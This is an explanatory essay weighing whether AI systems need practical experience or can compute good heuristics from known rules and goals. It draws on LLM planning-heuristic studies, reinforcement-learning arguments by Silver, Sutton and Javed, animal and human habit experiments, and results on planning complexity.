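In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) tested heuristics without such a selection. They rewrote 18 planning domains, with 20 tasks each, as Rust programs. A language model read the code that generates the possible next situations and the code that tests for the goal, then wrote a heuristic. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers used the first heuristic that compiled (that is, was valid code), whether or not it was any good.

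With these first attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the planner solved 207 of the 360 tasks. Without a heuristic, it solved 34. The best single heuristic designed by people solved 217, running in an established planner. When the researchers allowed GPT-4.1 up to ten attempts at each task, the total rose to 245. Most of the benefit therefore came before any trial runs, although a combination of six human-designed heuristics did better still, with 295. (That combination had an advantage, because its designers had picked the six by their results on the same set of problems.)

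Some of the failures show what a trial run can add. In a domain about buying goods at several markets, Anthropic's models often wrote heuristics that ran a full route-finding algorithm for every situation. The algorithm was a sensible basis for an estimate, but it took so long that the planner ran out of time on medium-sized tasks. With a much cruder measure of distance, the planner solved 16 of the 20 tasks. How much calculation a planner has time for depends on the computer and the time limit, and running the program once is an easy way to find out.

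In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (May 2026), Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp made the trial runs more informative. They wanted heuristics good enough for hill climbing, which moves to any situation with a lower estimate and never goes back. It gets stuck if no available step lowers the estimate. They call a heuristic "direct" if this never happens on any route hill climbing could take from the start. For a single task, finding such a heuristic is as hard as solving the task.

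Their program checked each candidate on the training tasks and stopped at the first failure. It then asked the language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a new heuristic, giving it the situation where the search had got stuck and the estimates for that situation and the ones that could follow it. In 30 runs over ten domains, the program needed an average of 3.4 candidates, whereas the earlier method always used 25. Four domains needed two or fewer on average, while Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, needed nine and Floortile eight. The final heuristics remained direct on nearly all the test tasks, most of which were much larger than the training tasks.

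These failures exposed mistakes in what the model had derived from the rules. Like the games Michie's program played against itself, they added no new information about the rules themselves.

### How much came from earlier reading

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about planning, including decades of papers on domains such as Blocksworld, so they may reproduce what researchers learned about a domain instead of deriving a heuristic from its description. Papernotes reports a result that is some evidence for this. Corrêa and colleagues left the domain file out of the request, so the model (a version of Google's Gemini 2.0) had no formal statement of the rules. The best heuristics still solved 368 tasks, compared with 423 for the full request. The shortened request did contain example tasks and samples of how the planner represents situations, which a model could use to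 identify a familiar domain and retrieve its rules from training.

Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless concluded that memory was not the whole explanation. In one test, they replaced every name in Blocksworld with a random string. According to Papernotes, the heuristics still solved 40 of the 90 tasks. The highest score with the ordinary names was 66, while FF, which does not use names, solved 24. A model might still have recognized Blocksworld from the pattern of its actions.

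An unpublished domain is a better test. Papernotes reports that the researchers had one called Rod-Rings, in which heuristics written by OpenAI's o3 solved 58 tasks and FF, running in a fast C++ planner, solved 59. On this evidence, a language model can write a useful heuristic for rules it has never seen. DeepSeek R1's heuristics had beaten FF in most of the familiar domains and o3's did not beat it in Rod-Rings, but FF had the faster software, so it is hard to say whether unfamiliarity made any difference.

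Tuisov and colleagues found other signs that their models relied on familiar words. GPT-4.1's first heuristics solved none of the 20 tasks in a domain called Pathways and one of the 20 in Settlers, and the researchers suggest that uninformative variable names and obscure goals were the cause. They also wrote two new domains, a version of the arcade game Pac-Man and a puzzle about reaching a certain kind of prime number by arithmetic. GPT-4.1's first heuristics solved 9 of the 20 Pac-Man tasks and 18 of the 20 prime-number tasks, while a simple formula that measures how far each part of the goal is from being met solved 14 and 20.

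Gestrin and Seipp gave language models the harder problem of inventing a heuristic that, like FF, works in any domain. Their method involved far more trial and error. In each run, language models rewrote existing heuristics 320 times, and a program tested each new version on up to 100 training tasks from ten domains. The program kept the most successful versions for further rewriting, along with some that were unusually fast or accurate.

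The best of the resulting heuristics solved 368 of 720 test tasks in domains not used in training, while the best of 19 heuristics designed by people solved 352. Gestrin and Seipp chose their leading heuristics by their test results, so part of this small margin may be luck. The heuristic that scored highest on the training tasks solved only 306 of the test tasks, fewer than FF.

The winning run produced a variant of FF with some extra penalties, even though it started from a heuristic that gives no guidance and the models were not given FF's code. Gestrin and Seipp concluded that the models had memorised FF from their training data. The trial runs had selected and improved a method that Hoffmann and Nebel published 25 years earlier.

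## The view that experience is necessary

The planning programs in the previous section all started from a complete description of the problem, written by a person. Nobody has written such a description of a hospital or of another person's mind. People who say that AI must learn from experience are usually thinking of cases like these, but they could mean either of two things. One is that nobody fully knows the structure of a real environment in advance, so a system has to keep learning it. The other is that a system would need experience even if it did know the structure. Only the second contradicts Ruthenis, who claims that if a system knows the structure and the goal, it can work out the heuristics. Someone could accept that claim and still think that no system in the real world ever meets its condition.

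### The limits of human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the best-known recent case for experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). They argue that imitating people can make an AI competent at many tasks but cannot take it far beyond what people know. They think developers have already used most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. They also expect an improving system to outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial data. The system's own interactions don't have this limitation, because they change as it improves.

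Silver and Sutton add that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. Calculation alone could find a new theorem, though, because it follows from axioms that somebody has already written down. The argument that experience is necessary is much stronger for facts such as the side effects of a new drug, which may not follow from anything on record.

Silver and Sutton also define experience broadly, as any data that a system generates by interacting with its environment, which can be a piece of software. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that generated a hundred million proofs by working with a proof checker. The checker contained the rules of proof from the start, so this was simulated practice. It is evidence that trial and error is valuable, but not that a system needs to act in the real world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge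 that earlier systems of this kind excelled in simulators, where the reward was precisely defined, but did not extend that success to messier real problems.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls for "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after someone acts on a system's answer. Developers often train language models instead on the opinions of experts, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its judges underrate. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who ate the cake, not an expert who read the recipe. For a health assistant, the reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

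An AI may need experience to learn its goal as well as its environment. Ruthenis's formula takes the goal as given, but someone who asks for help getting fitter has not said how much sleep they would give up for an extra run. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could select and combine the signals, and the user's reactions could correct it over time. A system with a perfect model of the human body might still have to learn what its user wants, although asking would often be enough.

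Silver and Sutton's most ambitious argument is historical. They suggest that an AI trained on the reasoning and expert answers of its day might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits 5,000 years ago, God 1,000 years ago, Newton's mechanics 300 years ago and quantum mechanics 50 years ago. They say people had to interact with the world to get beyond each way of thinking, by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without such interaction, they argue, even a very sophisticated AI would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

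People probably could not have got from spirits to quantum mechanics by thought alone. But the people in this story were wrong about the structure of the world, so it doesn't show what they could have done if they had known it. It also doesn't show that whoever does the reasoning must be the one to interact with the world. Newton worked out the motions of the planets largely from other people's observations, without experimenting on the planets.

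Silver and Sutton propose that a system should learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and plan with it rather than doing everything by trial and error. For example, their health assistant might consider recommending a local gym or a health podcast. It would use its model to predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each suggestion, choose accordingly, and correct the model if the prediction was wrong. In this design, the system learns E from experience and gets from E and G to a decision largely by calculation, as Ruthenis would expect.

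### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have given a reason to think that the correcting never ends, which they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (their 2024 wording, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), where an agent is any system that acts. According to a 2023 summary by the Canadian AI institute Amii of a talk by Javed, such an agent cannot represent the best value function and policy. It must rely on approximations, and one that works well in its present surroundings may work badly elsewhere.

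Sutton considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Javed pointed out that the two largest AI systems in the world could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. Faster computers would not help if everyone had them.

An agent with limited memory may need to keep updating even when the environment's rules never change. Suppose the weather alternates between 100 wet days and 100 dry days, and a forecaster can remember only one thing. If it stores a fixed forecast, such as "rain", it will be wrong half the time. If it instead stores each day's weather and predicts the same for the next day, it will be wrong only once every 100 days. A forecaster with enough memory to also count to 100 could avoid that error too.

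The small forecaster doesn't need trial and error to discover that "same as yesterday" is a good rule, since anyone who knows the weather pattern and the size of the forecaster's memory can work that out. It still has to keep looking at the sky, because the current weather is not part of the environment's structure. The big world hypothesis is therefore a strong argument for continued observation, but a weaker one for learning heuristics by practice.

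Alignment researchers had made a related point earlier. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains, an agent is part of its environment, so a model of the environment in every detail would have to include the agent in every detail. That part of the model alone would need to be as big as the agent. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in California.)

Some researchers are more optimistic about models. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", according to which neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. If so, an agent trained in a simulator learned from such data might perform well in the real world immediately. However, networks could also converge because their training data have the same gaps, so convergence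 is weak evidence that their shared model is accurate.

An approximate model can still produce good heuristics. In the earlier machine example, an operator who believes that a day of hard running has a 50% chance of breaking the machine will run it hard. If the real chance is 80%, this is a mistake, but it only lowers the value of a working machine from 60 to about 58, or 3%. In other environments, a much smaller error could be disastrous. We therefore can't judge the heuristics derived from a model just by knowing that the model is approximate, as every model is.

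### A theorem about agents inside their environment

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give the big world hypothesis a mathematical form. They assume that the environment can simulate any algorithm and that it is local, which means that the same rule applies everywhere and that what happens next in each place depends only on that place and its surroundings.

Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are either live or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid. In the theorem, an agent is likewise a finite part of the environment, with inputs, outputs and an internal state, and all its thinking happens through the environment's own rule.

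Lewandowski and colleagues first prove that such an agent's capacity is always finite, so it cannot produce every behaviour. For example, an agent with ten on/off memory cells has 1,024 possible internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it could not ring a bell exactly once every 2,000 steps. More memory would allow longer cycles, but their length would still be limited.

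The main theorem also depends on what the agent is trying to do. Lewandowski and colleagues give it the goal of maximising a quantity they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its behaviour is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low because its past does not help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from what came before.

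No general procedure can compute K, so for learning agents they use prediction errors instead. They measure interactivity as how much worse a predictor does if it stops learning now than if it continues. According to the theorem, finite capacity limits any agent that seeks to maximise this quantity, and if such an agent stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

The theorem's claim about stopping follows almost immediately from the choice of goal. If the agent's predictor stops learning, it is the same as the frozen one, so the difference between them is zero. The theorem doesn't cover agents with other goals. A program that only has to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe can learn a perfect policy and then stop learning without doing any worse. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity would also be able to learn other things.

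Continual learning, in their sense, also does not require contact with an outside world. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. It tried to act in ways that only a predictor that kept learning could predict. Deep linear networks, a simple kind of neural network, continued to do this, but the more common nonlinear networks they tested did not.

The whole rule of the Game of Life fits in one sentence, and an agent inside the grid could store it exactly. But the agent could not keep track of every cell or calculate everything that will happen. So the theorem limits how much an agent can know about the current situation and how much it can compute, but it does not prove that the agent can never know the structure of its environment. The two problems often occur together in practice, since knowing all the laws of physics would not be enough to know how a particular factory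 behaves.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, where they are trying to build agents on these principles. In a post quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton wrote that intelligence "is created and maintained from run-time experience", meaning experience a system has while it is in use. Developers usually stop changing a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before people use it. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes Oak Lab's alternative, a system that learns from each moment as it happens and keeps no record to review later.

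In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called the use of synthetic data "a big mistake". He argued that a program that generates such data is small, so the world it describes is small too, and will leave out the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed objected to synthetic data because people have to decide which data are worth generating. For a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, experts would have to understand the problem before they could produce the right data, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

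One of the interviewers replied that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed said that their engineers must have repeatedly compared the simulation with real roads and fixed its errors. If so, real experience was necessary, but much of it reached the cars through the engineers. This challenges the view that AI can do without experience altogether, but it does not show that each AI needs experience of its own.

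Javed had a better example, which is that nobody else can tell him which movements to make to say "Paris". If he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out, because their bodies differ. Some commenters on Ruthenis's post raised similar objections about the precision that physical skills require. But Javed's vocal tract is part of the environment's structure, and if he had a detailed model of it, he could in principle calculate the movements.

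Neither man opposes simulation itself. Javed said that agents should learn from simulators, provided that they make the simulators themselves and can correct them. Sutton explained AI's success in games and mathematics by saying that "we know the model", since the rules determine what each move or proof step will do. He thinks the field still lacks the ability to learn a model and then plan with it. This comes close to accepting Ruthenis's conditional, but Sutton objects that agents are not given a model outside games and mathematics.

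He even said there were no examples of a system that learns a model and plans with it, though he allowed that someone might find one. Javed immediately narrowed this to models built on concepts the system had discovered for itself. The original claim was too broad because MuZero, a DeepMind program that Silver helped create, had learned models of Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and Atari games, and planned with them.

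The concepts matter to Sutton because he wants a model to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" rather than work like a physics simulator. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton: AI should evolve by itself like a baby* (Hu, 2026) reports that example from one of his talks. His proposed design, Oak (short for Options and Knowledge), would build up to such questions in five steps, listed in the abstract of an earlier talk, *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS). The agent constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns a way to do it (an "option"), learns a model of what happens when it uses the option, and plans with that model.

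A household robot, for instance, might pick out "being at the charger" as a feature and practise getting there. Practice would give it the skill of reaching the charger and a model of the trip, including how long it takes, so it could then treat "go to the charger" as one step in a longer plan. Sutton said in the talk that it is not yet possible to build the full design, and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

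Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is instead committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning, Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without first training on human data.

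Much of this experience may be simulated. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Ineffable has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer" but has not released a paper, demonstration or benchmark result. If people design those universes, Silver is relying on something that Sutton and Javed distrust, although all three say AI should learn from experience. A system could become extremely capable in such a universe without any practical experience in the strict sense. Whether its skills would work outside the simulation depends on how accurate the simulation was.

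### Thinkism and situational intelligence

Others have argued that experience is necessary without proposing a way to build AI. In a 2008 essay, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined "thinkism" for what he considers the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the research lacks the necessary facts. Similarly, he wrote, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. In his view, simulations help, but someone has to check them against real systems, such as cells or patients, which change only at their own speed.

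Silver and Sutton agree about the speed, noting that drug trials take time however clever the designer is. They suggest that such delays could naturally slow AI's improvement of itself. Kelly's examples count against the expectation that a superintelligent AI would master biology within hours, but not against Ruthenis's conditional, because they all involve missing facts about how the world works. Kelly leaves open how many experiments a better thinker could avoid by choosing the most informative ones and learning more from each result.

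François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, came closer to denying the conditional itself. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is situational. A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. If he is right, there can be no general "heuristics generator" like Ruthenis's, which accepts any environment and produces good rules for it.

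Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s begins 1, 1, 1, 1. Half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so across all of them, predicting a 1 is right no more often than predicting a 0.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered Chollet in a post a few days later. He argued that the theorems are irrelevant because the real universe is highly ordered, not a random choice from all possible ones. Its patterns often continue, and a method that exploits this can do well on a huge range of problems. Yudkowsky conceded that people are not perfectly general problem-solvers, but argued that they solve a much more general problem than octopuses do. He said this is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses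 haven't, even though human evolution included no practice at it.

This is a good reply to the claim that general intelligence is impossible. It is less effective against the claim that experience is necessary, because the astronauts trained for years and engineers tested the rockets many times. But the no free lunch theorems don't support the claim that experience is necessary. They apply to methods that can learn about a problem only by trying possible answers. Ruthenis's generator receives a description of the problem at the start, and a method that can read the description doesn't have to treat all problems as equally likely.

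Chollet's octopus example has a similar gap. The transplanted brain would know nothing about its new body, so its failure would only show that ignorance is dangerous. To test whether knowing the structure is enough, someone would have to give the brain a complete model of the eight arms and the water around them, and enough time to think. Even then, calculating how the water would swirl around each arm could take far longer than moving the arm and feeling the result. A system that knew the whole structure might therefore still choose to practise in the sea rather than calculate the result.

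## How to tell whether a skill came from knowledge or from practice

A good driver has usually read the rules of the road and spent many hours at the wheel, so watching them drive does not show how much of their skill came from each. The same problem arises with most skilled animals and machines. Psychologists have been designing experiments to separate the two sources since at least 1930.

### A maze without food

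In the early 20th century, many psychologists thought that an animal's skills were habits, formed when rewards strengthened the link between a situation and a response. Michie's matchbox machine learned tic-tac-toe in roughly this way. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes these psychologists' favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought instead that a rat learned something like a map, which it could use to get whatever it wanted.

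In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this with three groups of hungry rats that ran a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onward. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook illustration, the third group did as well on day 12 as the first, although it had found food only once before and the first group had found it 11 times. If rewards had to build up the habit of taking the right turns, the third group should have improved slowly from day 11. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the maze before they had a reason to show it.

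However, according to *Tell me why*, an article about memory, getting out of the maze was itself a small reward during the first ten days, and even the rats that never found food improved a little. A defender of the older theory could therefore say that the late-fed rats already had the right habits and that food only gave them a reason to hurry.

The rats also learned the maze by walking through it, which is practical experience, although they had no practice at getting food there. The result fits Ruthenis's restated claim that experience is useful to the extent that it reveals the environment's structure, but it does not show that a rat can find a good route it has never walked. Tolman and colleagues tried to show this in 1946 with the "sunburst" maze, in which rats that had learned a roundabout path could choose among new ones, including one that pointed toward the food. In *Tolman's Sunburst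 Maze 80 Years on* (2026), Duvelle and Grieves combined the results of such experiments and found that they replicated poorly and gave little evidence that rats take shortcuts.

### Changing the goal after training

Another method is to change what an animal knows, prevent any further practice and see whether its behaviour changes. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the others to dislike the free food. Experimenters usually create this dislike by making a rat feel sick after eating the food.

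Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food arrived, so they could not learn to press less by receiving food they now disliked. Rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, although both groups had acquired equally strong dislikes. No press had ever led to illness, so the rats must have combined their knowledge that the lever produced this food with their separately learned dislike of it. In the notation used earlier, G had changed while E stayed the same, and the rats' behaviour changed without new practice.

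With practice, an animal can stop adjusting its behaviour when a reward loses its value. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarises a 1982 experiment by Adams in which some rats made 100 rewarded lever presses and others made 500 before the food lost its value. The rats that had made 100 presses then pressed less, while those that had made 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. Two rats could therefore press a lever equally well for different reasons, and only changing the food's value would reveal the difference.

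The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Klossek and colleagues trained 42 children aged three and four to touch two pictures of butterflies on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children saw both butterflies and could choose, while the rest saw one at a time. Every child watched about ten clips of each cartoon, then watched three clips from one of them five times, to make that cartoon boring. When the butterflies came back, the children who had been able to choose preferred the one that had played the other cartoon. The rest showed no preference, though they had seen about as many clips in training.

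Long training does not always have this effect in rats either. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some.

### Overtraining in people

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce the overtraining effect in people:

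| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Points toward cinema vouchers | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
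| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 day, 16 blocks of 20 seconds | 3 days, 96 blocks of 20 seconds |

In the shock experiment, people pressed a left or right pedal to protect the wrist on that side. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Responses for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other, and longer training made no significant difference. In the noise experiment, people who trained for 48 trials per signal adjusted less well than people who trained for four, but people who trained for 96 did not. None of the five experiments showed that longer training reliably made people less flexible.

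The two food experiments copied a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, which had found the effect in 31 people. Two other teams also failed to reproduce it, but many of their participants kept working for the unwanted food after only one day of training, and the teams suggested that habits had already formed by then. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought it more likely that these people still wanted the food. They ran a version with 107 students in which the devalued reward cost money. Training length again made no difference, and far fewer people kept responding for the devalued reward. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. People may therefore fail to adjust to a change because they didn't understand it, rather than because practice made them inflexible.

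Response speed is another clue. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes experiments in which people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with more training were more biased toward the responses they had practised most, but mainly when they answered within about a second. When they took two and a half to three seconds, the effect of the extra training had largely gone. They had both a habit and the knowledge to override it, and using the knowledge took longer. This fits Ruthenis's distinction between fast intuition and slow deliberation.

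### Reading the odds or sampling them

Another kind of experiment compares people who read a description of an environment with people who have to explore it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. In one problem, the options were 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. Half the students read the odds, while the others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample results before making one choice that counted.

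Only 36% of the readers chose the gamble, compared with 88% of the samplers. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The samplers seemed to give rare results too little weight. This helped them in this problem, where the gamble had the higher average value (3.2 points) and the rare result was getting nothing. It hurt them in a choice between a 10% chance of 32 points and a certain 3. The gamble was again worth 3.2 points on average, but only 20% of samplers took it, compared with 48% of readers. Across all six problems, readers picked the option with the higher average value 51% of the time and samplers 41%.

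The samplers typically looked at only 15 results per problem, so many never saw the rare one. In the problem with the 32 points, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw that prize, so the gamble seemed to them to always give zero points.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error accounts for almost the whole difference. They used prospect theory, which holds that people who know the odds give too much weight to small probabilities. The theory correctly predicted 63% of the readers' choices. It predicted only 27% of the samplers' choices from the true odds, but 69% from the frequencies each person had seen.

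In the largest analysis, sampling error explains a major part, but not all, of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and much smaller when both were risky. People who decided for themselves when to stop sampling missed at least one possible result in 36% of cases.

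Wulff and colleagues then looked only at cases where the frequencies a person saw were within a tenth of the true odds. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. Earlier studies that had reduced or removed sampling error in other ways still found an average gap of about 15 points. We cannot subtract this from 20 to get the share due to sampling error, because the studies used different problems and some of their methods changed how people sampled.

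Even accurate samples do not give people the same knowledge as a description. Someone who has seen a button give 3 points twenty times cannot be sure that it always will, but someone who has read the button's description knows. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, argued that such differences in knowledge about which results are possible or certain explain much of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. If so, much of the gap comes from what people know about the environment's structure, and a good description is more informative than a short period of practice.

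### A test for machines

These experiments suggest two ways to test an AI. The first is to vary how much it practises while keeping its knowledge of the structure the same. This is easier with an AI than with rats, because an experimenter can make identical copies of a program. Every copy receives the same complete rules, but one acts in the real environment a thousand times, another a hundred times and a third not at all. If the copy with no practice does as well as the others, practice was unnecessary for that task.

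If the practised copies do better, the rules may have left something out, or practice may have helped the copies work out some of the rules' consequences. To find out which, the experimenter can give another copy the same amount of practice in a simulator built only from the rules. If that copy does as well as the practised copies, they learned nothing important from the real environment that was missing from the rules.

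The other way is to change the knowledge and allow no practice. Suppose an experimenter tells a program that has learned ordinary tic-tac-toe that completing a line now loses, and withholds the results of all games during the test. A program that avoids completing lines from the first game is using the new rule, while one that keeps completing them may be following a habit. Michie's machine would fail this test. The experimenter should also tell another copy of the program about an irrelevant change, such as players now drawing triangles instead of circles, to check whether any announcement disrupts play. The rats that learned to dislike the free food were the same kind of control.

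The research on people suggests two precautions. The experimenter should check that the program has learned the new rule, for instance by asking it which of several finished games are wins. The experimenter should also test the program with both little and ample computing time, since the results may differ.

If a program passed this test, we would know that its behaviour depends on its knowledge of the rules or the goal, but not how it got the rest of its knowledge. Adams and Dickinson's rats passed, for example, even though they had learned what the lever did by pressing it.

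### Four confounds

Even a careful test can attribute a skill to knowledge when it came from practice. The most obvious danger, as with the heuristics for Blocksworld, is that the program's training data contained similar cases. Misère tic-tac-toe is well known, so a language model may have read advice about it. Inventing a game helps only if its structure is new. A game of picking numbers that add up to 15 looks nothing like tic-tac-toe but has the same structure, and a program that recognised this could reuse everything it had learned about the grid.

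After reading the rules, a program could also practise unobserved by playing thousands of games against itself before its first visible move, much as the people in Collins and colleagues' experiments seemed to play a few quick games in their heads. If the program then played well, experimenters still wouldn't know whether it had needed the simulated practice. They can investigate this by recording or limiting its computation between reading the rules and acting.

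Sometimes the person who chooses the program does the trial and error. If 25 programs each have a one-in-ten chance of doing well by luck, there is a 93% chance that at least one will. Someone who sees only that program may think it understood the rules. So it matters whether researchers test a language model's first planning heuristic or the best of 25. Animal experiments have the same problem. Duvelle and Grieves note that Tolman's rats came from strains that researchers had selectively bred using a maze, so some of the trial and error may have happened in earlier generations.

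Finally, the rules may have come from someone's experiments. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. The parents can use this figure without having seen a case, but only because other people vaccinated many children and counted the seizures. A program that receives the equations of a chemical plant also relies on other people's experiments. This isn't true of most games, because their inventors decide the rules. If a program ran the plant well from the equations alone, that would show that it needed no practical experience of its own, but not that the job could be done without anyone having had such experience.

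## Whether heuristics can be computed from known rules at a feasible cost

A program that has the correct equations for a chemical plant still has to work out which valve to open. Ruthenis's argument shows that the rules and the goal determine which heuristics are good, but calculating them would often take longer than anyone can wait, a problem computer scientists have studied in detail. A defender of practice can accept the argument and reply that a real system therefore has to try things out instead, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the length of the calculation.

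### How hard planning can be

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed one of the simplest kinds of planning problem. STRIPS is an early planning language that influenced PDDL. A task lists a finite number of facts, each true or false, and actions with preconditions and effects, like those of the rover that collects soil. All the facts are known, and the actions have no random effects. Bylander proved that deciding only whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete.

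PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. A problem in this class is PSPACE-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for the whole class. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, although Bylander noted that nobody had proved this.

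Time is the obstacle because 50 facts allow about 10^15 situations, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Memory is less of a problem. To find out whether a million steps can lead from one situation to another, a program can pick a possible halfway point and check whether half a million steps lead there and another half a million lead from there to the second situation. It splits each half again until it reaches single steps, which takes about 20 levels. The program therefore has to remember only about 20 situations at once, but at every level it may have to try every situation as the halfway point.

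Bylander's proof resembles the one for Magic: The Gathering. It turns each step of a Turing machine with a limited tape into a few actions, and the goal is reachable only if the machine accepts its input. The proof needs only actions with two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS with One Precondition and One Effect* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work reduced this to two preconditions and one effect. The difficulty of tasks whose actions have only one of each is still unknown. The paper also describes a search, lasting about two weeks, which found that no such task with six facts, and so 64 possible situations, needs more than 39 actions.

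The result for chess is stronger because it does not depend on the assumption about PSPACE. *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) considers boards of any size, since the ordinary board has a fixed size, and omits the rule that ends long games in a draw. It proves that this generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. The time that any method needs for the hardest positions therefore grows exponentially as the board grows.

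But neither result is an argument for practical experience, because the hardest tasks are as hard for a system that practises as for one that calculates. Suppose a learner could always find a plan after a reasonable amount of practice in the real environment. In Bylander's tasks, a computer can work out the result of any action almost instantly from the rules. It could therefore run the same learner in a simulation and solve every planning task in a reasonable time, which computer scientists assume is impossible.

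This reasoning fails where simulating an action takes much longer than performing it, as with the octopus's arms in water. An engineer who knew the equations of airflow exactly might still test a model wing in a wind tunnel, in effect using the tunnel as a fast special-purpose computer. Ruthenis's restated claim, that experience is useful only insofar as it reveals the environment's structure, does not account for this case.

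### What worst-case results leave open

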